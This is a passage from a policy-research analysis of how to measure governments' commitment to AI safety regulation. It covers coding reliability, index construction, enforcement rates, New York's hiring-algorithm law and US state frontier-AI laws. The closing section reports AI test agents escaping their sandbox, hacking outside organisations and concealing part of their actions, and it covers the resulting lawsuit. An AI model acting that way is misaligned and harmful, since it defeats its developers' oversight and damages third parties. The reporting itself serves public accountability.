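They agree on 92 of the 100 incidents, which sounds excellent. But each of them found a formal step in only 6% of cases, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 88.7% of the time (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

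κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here the coders' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two coders agree mostly on incidents where neither saw a formal step. Of the ten incidents where at least one of them saw a formal step, they agree on two.

Formal steps against frontier developers are rare, so percentage agreement will nearly always make a dataset about them look more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues' coders agreed on only 76% of their judgements, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.5. That is better evidence of a shared understanding than the 92% above. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also works with more than two coders and with missing codes.

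When kappa is low, the disagreements usually show which instruction was unclear. Perhaps one coder counted a public letter that cited the statute and the other didn't. The researchers can then rewrite the instruction, but they should test it on new cases, because coders who have already discussed the old ones will agree on them even if the instruction is still unclear.

The Global Index relies on review instead. A country researcher codes the evidence, a coordinator or regional supervisor checks it, an independent reviewer assesses it again, and a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. Reviewers can return a questionnaire several times before approving it. This probably catches many mistakes, but it doesn't test whether two people working independently would choose the same code.

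Agreement is also no guarantee of validity. Two coders could count a regulator's press releases with a kappa of 1.

### Combining the items

Suppose one state scores 0.9 on law and 0.1 on application, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both states have an arithmetic average of 0.5, so they look equally committed. The geometric average, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0.3 for the first state and 0.5 for the second.

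An arithmetic average lets a strong law make up for weak application, point for point. A geometric average penalises the imbalance, so a government gains more by raising its weaker score. If the first state raised its law score from 0.9 to 1, its geometric average would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32. If it instead raised its application score from 0.1 to 0.2, the average would rise to 0.42. Either change would raise its arithmetic average from 0.50 to 0.55.

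The geometric average fits the idea that a law does little until someone applies it, but it can be too harsh. A state that scores zero on application gets zero overall, even if its law took effect last month and no incident has happened since.

The Global Index uses arithmetic averages throughout, with 60% of the weight on AI policy, 10% on civil society engagement and 30% on enabling conditions such as the rule of law. Its auditors used an adapted tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to recalculate the ranks under 47 combinations of scaling, weights and averaging. Geometric averaging changed the ranks most, mainly because so many countries had scores of zero. The auditors had already reduced its effect by adding 50 to each pillar score before averaging and subtracting 50 afterwards. With that adjustment and equal weights, scores of 90 and 10 have a geometric average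 of about 42 instead of 30.

The published ranges leave out the geometric results and cover only the 15 arithmetic versions of the index, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. The range is 6 to 11 for Britain, 21 to 33 for the United States, 37 to 44 for South Korea and 40 to 72 for China. Adeleke and colleagues defend arithmetic averaging as a way to give credit in a young field where few countries have balanced profiles. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the ranges understate how much the ranks depend on the choice of average.

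When we measure commitment, we want to know the gap between law and application. Any average hides some of that gap, so it is better to publish the two scores side by side. If a funder or newspaper insists on one number, researchers can give both averages so that readers can see how much they differ.

### Estimating a hidden trait from imperfect indicators

A latent-variable model assumes that a hidden trait influences several visible ratings, each with its own error. It estimates the most likely level of the trait from those ratings, giving more weight to the ones that track the trait closely.

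Linzer and Staton (2015), in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012*, built such a model for courts in 200 countries. They combined eight indicators, some of which rated judicial independence directly while others were indirect, such as the share of a country's money that people keep in banks. People are more likely to trust banks with their savings where they believe that institutions such as courts protect property. For an indicator with only two ratings, low and high, their formula reduces to:

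P(high) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(x − τ)))

Here *x* is the country's hidden level of independence, from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold at which a high rating becomes as likely as a low one. β is the indicator's sensitivity to *x*. Linzer and Staton estimated β at 12.2 for a measure of limits on the executive and 3.0 for Feld and Voigt's measure of judicial independence in practice. For a country 0.2 above the threshold, an indicator with a β of 12.2 would give a high rating 92% of the time, and one with a β of 3.0 would do so 65% of the time.

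The model also assumes that a country's level of judicial independence in one year is probably close to its level the year before, but it allows sudden jumps. In Spain, it shows an abrupt rise after Franco's death.

Cuba shows the model's advantage over a simple average. In the 1980s a new rating of "law and order" entered the data, and Cuba scored well on it because it measures social order as well as judicial independence. Cuba's simple average jumped, but the model gave little weight to the new rating, which had low sensitivity and disagreed with the other ratings. Linzer and Staton still recommend that researchers who can't fit a model average the available scores rather than pick one arbitrarily.

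AI researchers could use the same method to combine response rates, expert surveys and records of who checked developers' claims. But a high β shows only that an indicator tracks whatever the indicators have in common. If most of the inputs depend on published documents, the model could precisely estimate how much each government publishes rather than how committed it is. Linzer and Staton stress that their model depends on a theoretical argument about how the hidden trait should affect the indicators.

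### Comparing the scores with other evidence

Convergent validation checks whether different measures of the same concept agree. For AI commitment, researchers could compare the record of formal steps with a survey of lawyers who represent developers before each regulator. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices whose average correlations were only 33% to 47%, even though these indices are meant to measure something simpler than commitment. With so little agreement, a government could probably find an index that rates it favorably.

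Agreement between two measures can also mislead if they share an error. *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2014) examined 13 measures and found support for those that cover independence in practice, provided that users watch for correlated errors and missing data. It found weaker evidence for measures of formal rules. Linzer and Staton add that research teams agree most about developed countries and disagree more about poor ones, for which data are also most often missing.

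Discriminant validation is a check that the score isn't measuring something else. For AI commitment, the most likely alternatives are national wealth and general state capacity, since a rich state with a competent civil service tends to meet deadlines on any subject. A score that correlated at 0.95 with income per person would add almost no new information. The overall score of the Global Index could hardly pass this test, because almost a third of it consists of conditions such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and public service delivery. It would be fairer to test its AI policy scores alone.

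With few countries, it may work better to compare how each government enforces different laws. Suppose a government has fined large technology companies several times under competition law but has never used its AI safety rule, despite three qualifying incidents. It evidently has lawyers and is willing to confront powerful firms, so a general inability to enforce rules is unlikely to explain why it hasn't acted. It may still lack people who understand AI models, which researchers would have to check separately.

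In predictive validation, we check whether a measure reproduces a relationship that we already have reason to believe. Adcock and Collier call this nomological validation and sum it up as "Assume the Hypothesis, Evaluate the Measure". In one of their examples, a graded measure of democracy supported the theory that democracies don't fight each other, while a yes-or-no measure did not, although the two measures were strongly associated. This counted in favour of the graded measure. We can't then use that measure as fresh evidence for the same theory, because that would be circular.

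Linzer and Staton point to several studies that used their judicial independence scores and found what theory would suggest. For instance, parties were more willing to accept election results where courts were more independent. AI safety has few established relationships of this kind. One workable test is to fix each government's score at the end of a year, publish a forecast of how that government will respond to its next qualifying incidents, and count how often the forecast is right. The forecasts should include incidents involving a prized domestic developer.

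The AI governance instruments that are most explicit about their scoring have not yet been tested against a regulator's record of enforcement. The audit of the Global Index examined missing data, statistical coherence and the stability of its ranks. Prabhakar and colleagues have proposed such a test for their design scores but have not yet run it.

### What a handful of cases can establish

Suppose a regulator took a formal step on six of eight incidents, a response rate of 75%. If we treat the eight as a sample of how it usually behaves, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate is about 35% to 97%, so it could be ignoring most incidents or almost none. A country with two or three frontier developers would probably have fewer than eight incidents to count.

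Comparing only a few jurisdictions makes testing harder, because even strong correlations can arise by chance. In a sample of five, two measures have to correlate at about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the 114 countries in Voigt and colleagues' study of courts, about 0.18 is enough. A correlation of 0.7 across five jurisdictions, whether between law and application or between commitment and wealth, could therefore be due to luck.

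A latent-variable model can't make up for missing observations. Linzer and Staton's dataset was missing 58% of its 78,520 possible ratings, but it still had more than 33,000. Where a country had few ratings in a given year, its estimate stayed closer to the model's starting assumption, which was usually based on neighbouring years. South Korea's AI Basic Act is so new that there are almost no earlier years to draw on. Estimates would depend heavily on the researcher's starting assumptions, and another researcher with different assumptions could reach a different ranking from the same events.

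Publishing "six of eight", with the names and dates of the incidents, is more honest than publishing "75%", because readers can see how much the result would change if one case had gone the other way.

### Cybersecurity maturity and what households experience

Measures of cybersecurity can look sound from inside government but miss what happens outside it. The Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations rates a country's institutions on five dimensions, in five stages from "start-up" to "dynamic". Assessors base the ratings mainly on workshops with officials, regulators, industry and civil society. The model's developers and partners have used it more than 120 times in over 85 countries, and donors use the results to decide where to spend.

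Albayaydh and Flechais compared what the model measures with research on people who live with internet-connected cameras and voice assistants. A country can advance in the model by passing a data protection law. In Albayaydh and Flechais's earlier fieldwork in Jordan, household members and visitors often didn't know devices were recording them, and had no accessible way to use whatever rights the law gave them. Research on domestic workers in China found that those most exposed to cameras at home were least able to invoke the law against their employers.

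They also read 15 published country assessments to see whether these problems appeared. Fourteen clearly described gaps in public awareness, and twelve described official reporting channels that people rarely used or couldn't easily find. Problems with cost and infrastructure appeared mainly in poorer countries, but problems with awareness and reporting appeared even in the assessments of Britain and Switzerland. None of the 15, including those of countries with higher maturity, covered who in a household controlled a device and who was only recorded by it.

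The paper collected no new survey data, and its most detailed fieldwork comes from one country. The two researchers used an AI tool to help with the first round of coding and then checked the results, but they used no independent second coder and calculated no agreement statistic. They write that nine reports clearly described problems with cost or infrastructure, but the country entries in their table show only seven, a discrepancy that a second coder might have caught.

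A test of AI commitments should ask people who have to use the system as well as those who run it. An engineer at an AI developer who wants to report a dangerous flaw, or an outside researcher who has found one, may know whether the official channel works even if the ministry doesn't. Albayaydh and Flechais propose testing complaint channels as a mystery shopper would. A security researcher with a real finding could do the same with an AI regulator, recording how many steps the report took and how long the regulator took to reply.

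### Secrecy, publicity and changing rules

When investigations are confidential, researchers can't fill the gaps by searching harder, but they can still publish a range, as with the unknown duties in the audit of US agencies. If a regulator acted on two of eight incidents, took no action on three and won't discuss the other three, its response rate is between 25% and 62.5%. The range would narrow if the regulator published an annual total of its confidential cases.

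Publicity creates a subtler bias, because the same news story can put an incident in the researcher's dataset and push the regulator to act. Suppose a regulator acts on six of the ten incidents that reach the press and one of the ten that don't. Its true response rate is 35%, but a researcher who relies on the press will report 60%.

Comparing two lists of incidents gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. If one list has 12 incidents, another has 10 and they share 6, the standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together the lists contain 16 different incidents, so about four are on neither. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but famous incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

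Both government rules and the measures of commitment change during the period being studied. The Global Index changed its scoring so much between its two editions that Adeleke and colleagues compare only basic facts across them, such as whether a framework exists and is enforceable. A researcher tracking AI regulators should score at least one year under both the old rule and the new one. Otherwise a government could appear to have become more responsive just because it narrowed its definition of a serious incident.

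### Governments that act for the score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell added that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

If a widely read index ranked regulators by the lag between an incident and the first formal step, a regulator could send every developer a standard information request the morning after an incident. Its lag would fall to one day while its investigations took as long as before, so lag would no longer distinguish active regulators from slow ones, as Goodhart would predict. If staff wrote these letters instead of studying the incidents, the investigations would also get worse, which was Campbell's concern.

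Some indicators are harder to game. For example, a regulator can't raise its response rate by sending repeated letters about one incident. Researchers can also read a random sample of cases in full, without telling governments in advance which ones. A regulator that sends letters only for appearance will then have to produce a file showing what it did with the replies.

The best protection is probably to give the most weight to acts that require a government to give something up, as the measures of central banks and courts did. But a government can stage even these if it chooses the case, for example by publicly punishing a developer that has already fallen out of favour. Researchers therefore need to know which cases the regulator passed over, as well as the ones it announced.

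## Do few penalties mean weak commitment or good compliance?

A regulator that almost never penalises anyone may oversee companies that obey the law, or it may fail to notice when they break it. The number of penalties to expect in a year depends on four quantities:

expected penalties = firms × violation rate × detection rate × sanction rate

The violation rate is the share of firms that break the rule. The detection rate is the share of violators that the regulator catches, and the sanction rate is the share of caught violators that it penalises.

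Suppose three countries have the same rule and 20 firms each.

| | Violation rate | Detection rate | Sanction rate | Expected penalties | Violators that escape a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Country B | 50% | 9% | 90% | 0.81 | 9.19 |
| Country C | 50% | 90% | 9% | 0.81 | 9.19 |

Suppose three countries have the same AI safety rule and issue equally few penalties for breaking it. In country A, this is because nearly every firm complies. In country B, half the firms break the rule, but the regulator misses most of them. In country C, violations are just as common, and the regulator knows about them but lets most of the firms off.

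More years of data wouldn't help. If the firms act independently, each country has no penalties in about 44% of years, and the chances of one, two or three penalties are also the same for each country.

The number of penalties can fall because a regulator has improved. If B's regulator suddenly started catching 90% of violators, the expected number of penalties would rise to 8.1 a year. Firms would presumably notice, and if the violation rate then fell to 5%, the number would drop back to 0.81. A researcher who saw only the drop might conclude that the regulator had lost interest. To tell A from B, researchers have to measure violations independently of the regulator's findings.

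### When a rule asks for little

Suppose an independent survey confirms that 19 of the 20 firms obey the rule. The regulator may still deserve little credit, because the government may have chosen a rule that the firms already followed.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe this selection problem for treaties. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that orchestras with less time to rehearse play easier music. States also avoid commitments they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose easy treaties.

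Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Safety laws that build on frameworks developers write themselves, as the EU's and California's do, could be shallow in this sense if the developers would have followed the same frameworks anyway.

A more demanding agreement needs a stronger threat of punishment. In the researchers' model, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. Each gains if both cut tariffs, but gains more by cheating. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of never cooperating again can sustain a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an interest rate of 5%, but they show why compliance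 with a mild rule is weak evidence that a demanding one would work without penalties.

Their historical examples mostly fit the argument. Most of the cuts in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments agreed to deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic, although countries had used sanctions only once under the previous system. The researchers acknowledge that some arms treaties of the period made deep cuts without providing for enforcement, but they question how much these treaties changed, since the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was gone.

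von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure the selection problem for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a government promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. The fund usually encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

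A conventional analysis can adjust for visible differences between countries, such as economic growth, but not for a government's private enthusiasm for open markets. Von Stein used a model designed to allow for such hidden differences and estimated that they accounted for between 31% and 95% of the treaty's apparent effect. The remaining effect was a reduction of about 13 percentage points in the probability of restrictions in the first year after a country lifted them, and almost nothing after that.

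Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's method and conclusion. They argued that the model could not produce reliable estimates because one of its variables identified nearly all the signatories in advance. When they reran it without accounting for selection and changed nothing else, the estimated effect for countries that had only just lifted restrictions was 13.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 with selection included. On that evidence, selection matters but explains much less than von Stein claimed. They also pointed out that a treaty can both attract governments that intend to comply and hold them to it later, and that a government may reform its policies before signing because it expects to be bound.

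The statistical dispute is hard to settle from outside, but both sides' arguments depend on what countries did before they signed. Knowing what developers did before a law took effect would likewise help researchers judge AI rules. Suppose 19 of 20 developers report serious incidents after a law takes effect. If all 19 already did so voluntarily, the law has changed nothing so far. If only 12 did, seven more now report, though some might have started anyway. The baseline should come from before the law was seriously under discussion, or researchers will miss the developers that changed in anticipation.

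### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City is a rare case where an AI regulator's findings can be compared with those of outsiders. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Detecting violations is a similar problem with frontier developers, although they are very different from these employers.

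In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure compliance independently. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' results and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

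A compliance rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used the kind of tool the law covers. Others may have sent their notices by email, or hidden their reports where the students couldn't find them. The law also applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

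Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not the violators, because they don't know which employers the law covers. Even the number of firms in the formula is unknown. A frontier AI law could have the same problem if its duties depend on facts that only the developer knows, such as how much computing power it used in training.

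The published reports may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of their 386 ratios fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some of those auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a bad result could expose an employer to a discrimination claim, which might cost far more than the city's penalty. A year after the students' search, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit report under the law and found 44.

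The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

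If all 17 were real violations and included the one that the city found, the department's detection rate was about 6%, lower than that of the invented regulator in country B. If only eight were real, the rate was still only 12.5%. These figures cover only employers that had published something. The reviews couldn't detect an employer that used a tool and published nothing, which would be a more serious breach.

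Complaints were not a good substitute for reviews. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. That alone made a low number of complaints poor evidence that job applicants were satisfied, and applicants also have difficulty knowing that a tool has screened them.

The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective, and criticised the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. Wright and colleagues put more of the blame on the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Both explanations are plausible. The department could have reviewed public documents more thoroughly, but it might not have been able to find out which of the employers that disclosed nothing were using a tool.

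The department accepted most of the recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. By November 2026 it also had a new commissioner, a larger budget and more technical staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). If the number of penalties now rises, it will probably be because the department has become better at finding violations, rather than because employers have become less careful.

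### Does inspection change what companies do?

Country A's regulator could find few violators because its inspections deter violations, or because firms there would have complied anyway. Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones usually can't show which is true. Inspectors tend to visit places where something has gone wrong, so the firms they inspect often already have worse records. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

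California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which provided a way around the problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The Department of Labor's review of the study explains that they looked at how each group changed over time. Since chance decided which workplaces were inspected, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the inspections.

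Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or made firms more likely to close. This is good evidence that a regulator can change behaviour by inspecting workplaces, so one that inspects often and issues few fines may be achieving a lot.

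The experiment can't simply be repeated with AI developers, because there are too few of them to form two groups and serious AI incidents are much rarer than workplace injuries. But a regulator could randomly choose which models, safety claims or months to inspect, which would help measure violations as well as deter them.

If inspectors in each invented country thoroughly examined five of its 20 firms, chosen at random, they would have a 25% chance of picking the one firm breaking the rule in A and a 98% chance of picking at least one of the ten in B. Five such inspections would reveal far more than years of penalty statistics, provided that the inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. New York's experience suggests that somebody should also check whether they do.

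### Fines, orders and appeals in European data protection

The formula treats a sanction as a single event, but regulators can sanction a company in several ways, and courts can overturn their decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, national authorities can issue reprimands, order a company to change or stop a practice, and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A country's record can look very different depending on which of these sanctions researchers count.

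In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding information for users, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority did not fine OpenAI at that stage, so a table of fines for that spring would omit one of the strongest actions any European regulator had taken against a frontier developer.

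Two months later the Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending users' data to the United States. Ireland's draft decision had proposed an order to suspend the transfers but no fine. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, required the fine after some of the other authorities objected. The suspension order was less drastic in practice than it sounded, because the EU approved a new legal framework for transfers before Meta's deadline to stop them.

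Appeals also change the record. In 2019 Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined the telecoms company 1&1 9.55 million euros because callers could obtain a customer's details by giving a name and date of birth. A court in Bonn agreed in 2020 that the company had broken the law, but it considered the violation less serious and cut the fine to 900,000 euros. A dataset that kept the original figure would overstate the penalty more than tenfold, while one that recorded only "fine reduced on appeal" might suggest that the case had failed.

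Researchers should record the order, the announced fine and the final amount in separate columns, each with its date. They should hesitate to lower a regulator's score for an occasional loss in court, because that would reward regulators for taking only easy cases. But a regulator that repeatedly loses on the facts probably has a problem with its investigations.

### The case for persuasion

In country C the regulator knows about most violations but penalises very few of them. This could be good practice under one respectable theory, although it looks like weakness.

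Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that regulators should normally start with persuasion. Many companies want to obey the law, or at least to be known for obeying it, and may not have understood what it required. Punishing them immediately is expensive and can turn cooperative managers into resentful ones who disclose as little as possible. The regulator should escalate only if a company keeps refusing to cooperate, first to warnings, then to fines, and finally to measures such as withdrawing its licence. Most enforcement takes place through persuasion, at the bottom of this "enforcement pyramid", so a regulator that follows the theory will impose few penalties.

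Downs and colleagues describe a similar argument in international law. The "managerial" school holds that states mostly break treaties because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply or circumstances have changed. If so, clarification and technical help will do more good than punishment. This could easily apply to a new AI law. For example, if a developer and a regulator honestly disagree about what counts as a serious incident, a fine won't clarify the definition.

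The usual reply is that persuasion works only if the company believes something worse will follow. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves argue that a regulator can be gentle when it has severe powers in reserve. Downs and colleagues make the point more forcefully against the managerial school. After the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan's battleship *Yamato* turned out 95% heavier than announced, a gap that ambiguity in the treaty's text could not explain. Publicizing violations would have helped only if other governments had been willing to react.

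Suppose a developer can save 10 million euros by skipping a required test, and the penalty is 50 million. In country A, the chance of a penalty is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the expected penalty is 40.5 million euros and running the test is cheaper. In B and C, the chance is 8.1% and the expected penalty is about 4 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip the test. It makes no difference to the developer whether the regulator failed to see the violation or saw it and did nothing.

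Most developers care about more than money, and a regulator's threat of a penalty is more efficient when reserved for companies that refuse to correct a violation. Suppose a regulator catches nine violators and penalises one, a sanction rate of 11%. In one version, eight firms fix the problem after a warning, the regulator confirms that they have, and it penalises the only firm that refused. In another, all nine ignore the warning and the regulator penalises one as an example to the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend something like the first version, where the sanction rate among firms that refused is 100%, and not the second, where it is 11%.

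Persuasion also has to produce compliance. If half the firms in C are still breaking the rule after five years of friendly letters, the regulator can't plausibly call its leniency an effective strategy.

### Telling restraint from neglect

To judge a regulator with few penalties, researchers can look for the following.

| Observation | Suggests restraint | Suggests neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that no complaint prompted | Regular, with some chosen at random | Rare, or none |
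| An outside check of cases the regulator reviewed | Finds few violations that the regulator missed | Finds many |
| Files closed without a penalty | Record the violation and confirm its correction | Give no reason, or accept the firm's assurance |
| Firms that refuse to correct a violation | Face a stronger step within a fixed time | Receive another letter |
| Violation rate compared with the years before the rule | Has fallen | Has not changed, or nobody has measured it |

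The outside check is the most useful test of whether a regulator can detect violations, and it can be simple. In New York, the auditors reread 32 documents and made some telephone calls. A poor result doesn't establish indifference, because an agency that wants to enforce a law may have nobody who understands the technology. If the government hires the missing experts once it knows about the problem, lack of capacity was probably a large part of the explanation. Leaving the agency unchanged for several years would mean the government had chosen to neglect it.

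A regulator's treatment of firms that refuse to cooperate is better evidence of its willingness to enforce the rules, particularly when the government would like to protect the firm. There may be only one or two such cases in a decade. Researchers should compare them with how the regulator treats smaller or foreign firms that commit similar violations. If the regulator is patient only with a national champion, it is hard to argue that it generally prefers persuasion to penalties.

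Much of this evidence is in files that outsiders can't see. However long a regulator has gone without imposing a fine, a researcher should record its commitment as unknown if it publishes no totals, no auditor has seen the files, and nobody has independently measured violations.

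## What does the record of the United States show?

The United States needs at least two scores, one for the federal government and one for the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers, while Congress has passed none, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI on their own.

### What the state laws require

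California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and comply with it. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new model. Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

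Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The state's Attorney General enforces the law.

Under SB 53, a company writes and publishes its own framework, but it breaks the law if it ignores that framework or misleads the public about its compliance. How much the Act requires therefore depends on what each company chose to promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, described the minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). For a company with a modest framework, SB 53 would be a shallow rule in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

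The New York and Illinois laws also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Illinois followed California's example with SB 315. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, WXXI News reported. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act did not yet apply during the incidents of summer 2026, so most of the evidence on how a state uses such a law comes from California.

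### An incident that the law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

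At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's law on critical safety incidents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Act mostly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the Act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

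The exclusion may be narrower than that. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. An outside inquiry found that the agents had concealed part of what they did, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that nothing in the episode made mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage materially more likely. A researcher coding qualifying incidents should record both readings, because the response rate depends on which one is right.

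The officials interpreted SB 53 to mean that the attack was not a qualifying incident, so the law did not require a report. Under that interpretation, California's response rate under the law is undefined.

Developers may have reported other incidents in private. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If she can't tell whether developers are complying, a researcher relying on public documents probably can't either.

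Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to propose changes to the law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked for advice by 16 November on reporting a range of loss-of-control incidents, placing external evaluators in AI companies, having the companies' frameworks independently verified, and requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies. In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which included outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but after the attack the company called for a stronger SB 53, including a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation.

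Newsom also signed two laws in 2026 that set standards for external evaluators and provide for their registration, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted without waiting for a new law. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes a formal investigation, which Bonta had announced in September, and a subpoena his office served around the end of that month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, about seven weeks after the subpoena and 118 days after OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the attack.

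California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this figure is the company's own count and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

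CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's objection that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories had found. The company said it had investigated openly and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's objection has some merit, since Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of its own. Four advocacy groups brought a private case in the same court that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. This case isn't a formal step, because no public authority brought it. But Bonta had reasons to start with OpenAI, which by its own account learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. His office also says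 it is monitoring the rest of the industry. If a year passes and no other developer has received even an information request over a similar breach, OpenAI's objection will look stronger.

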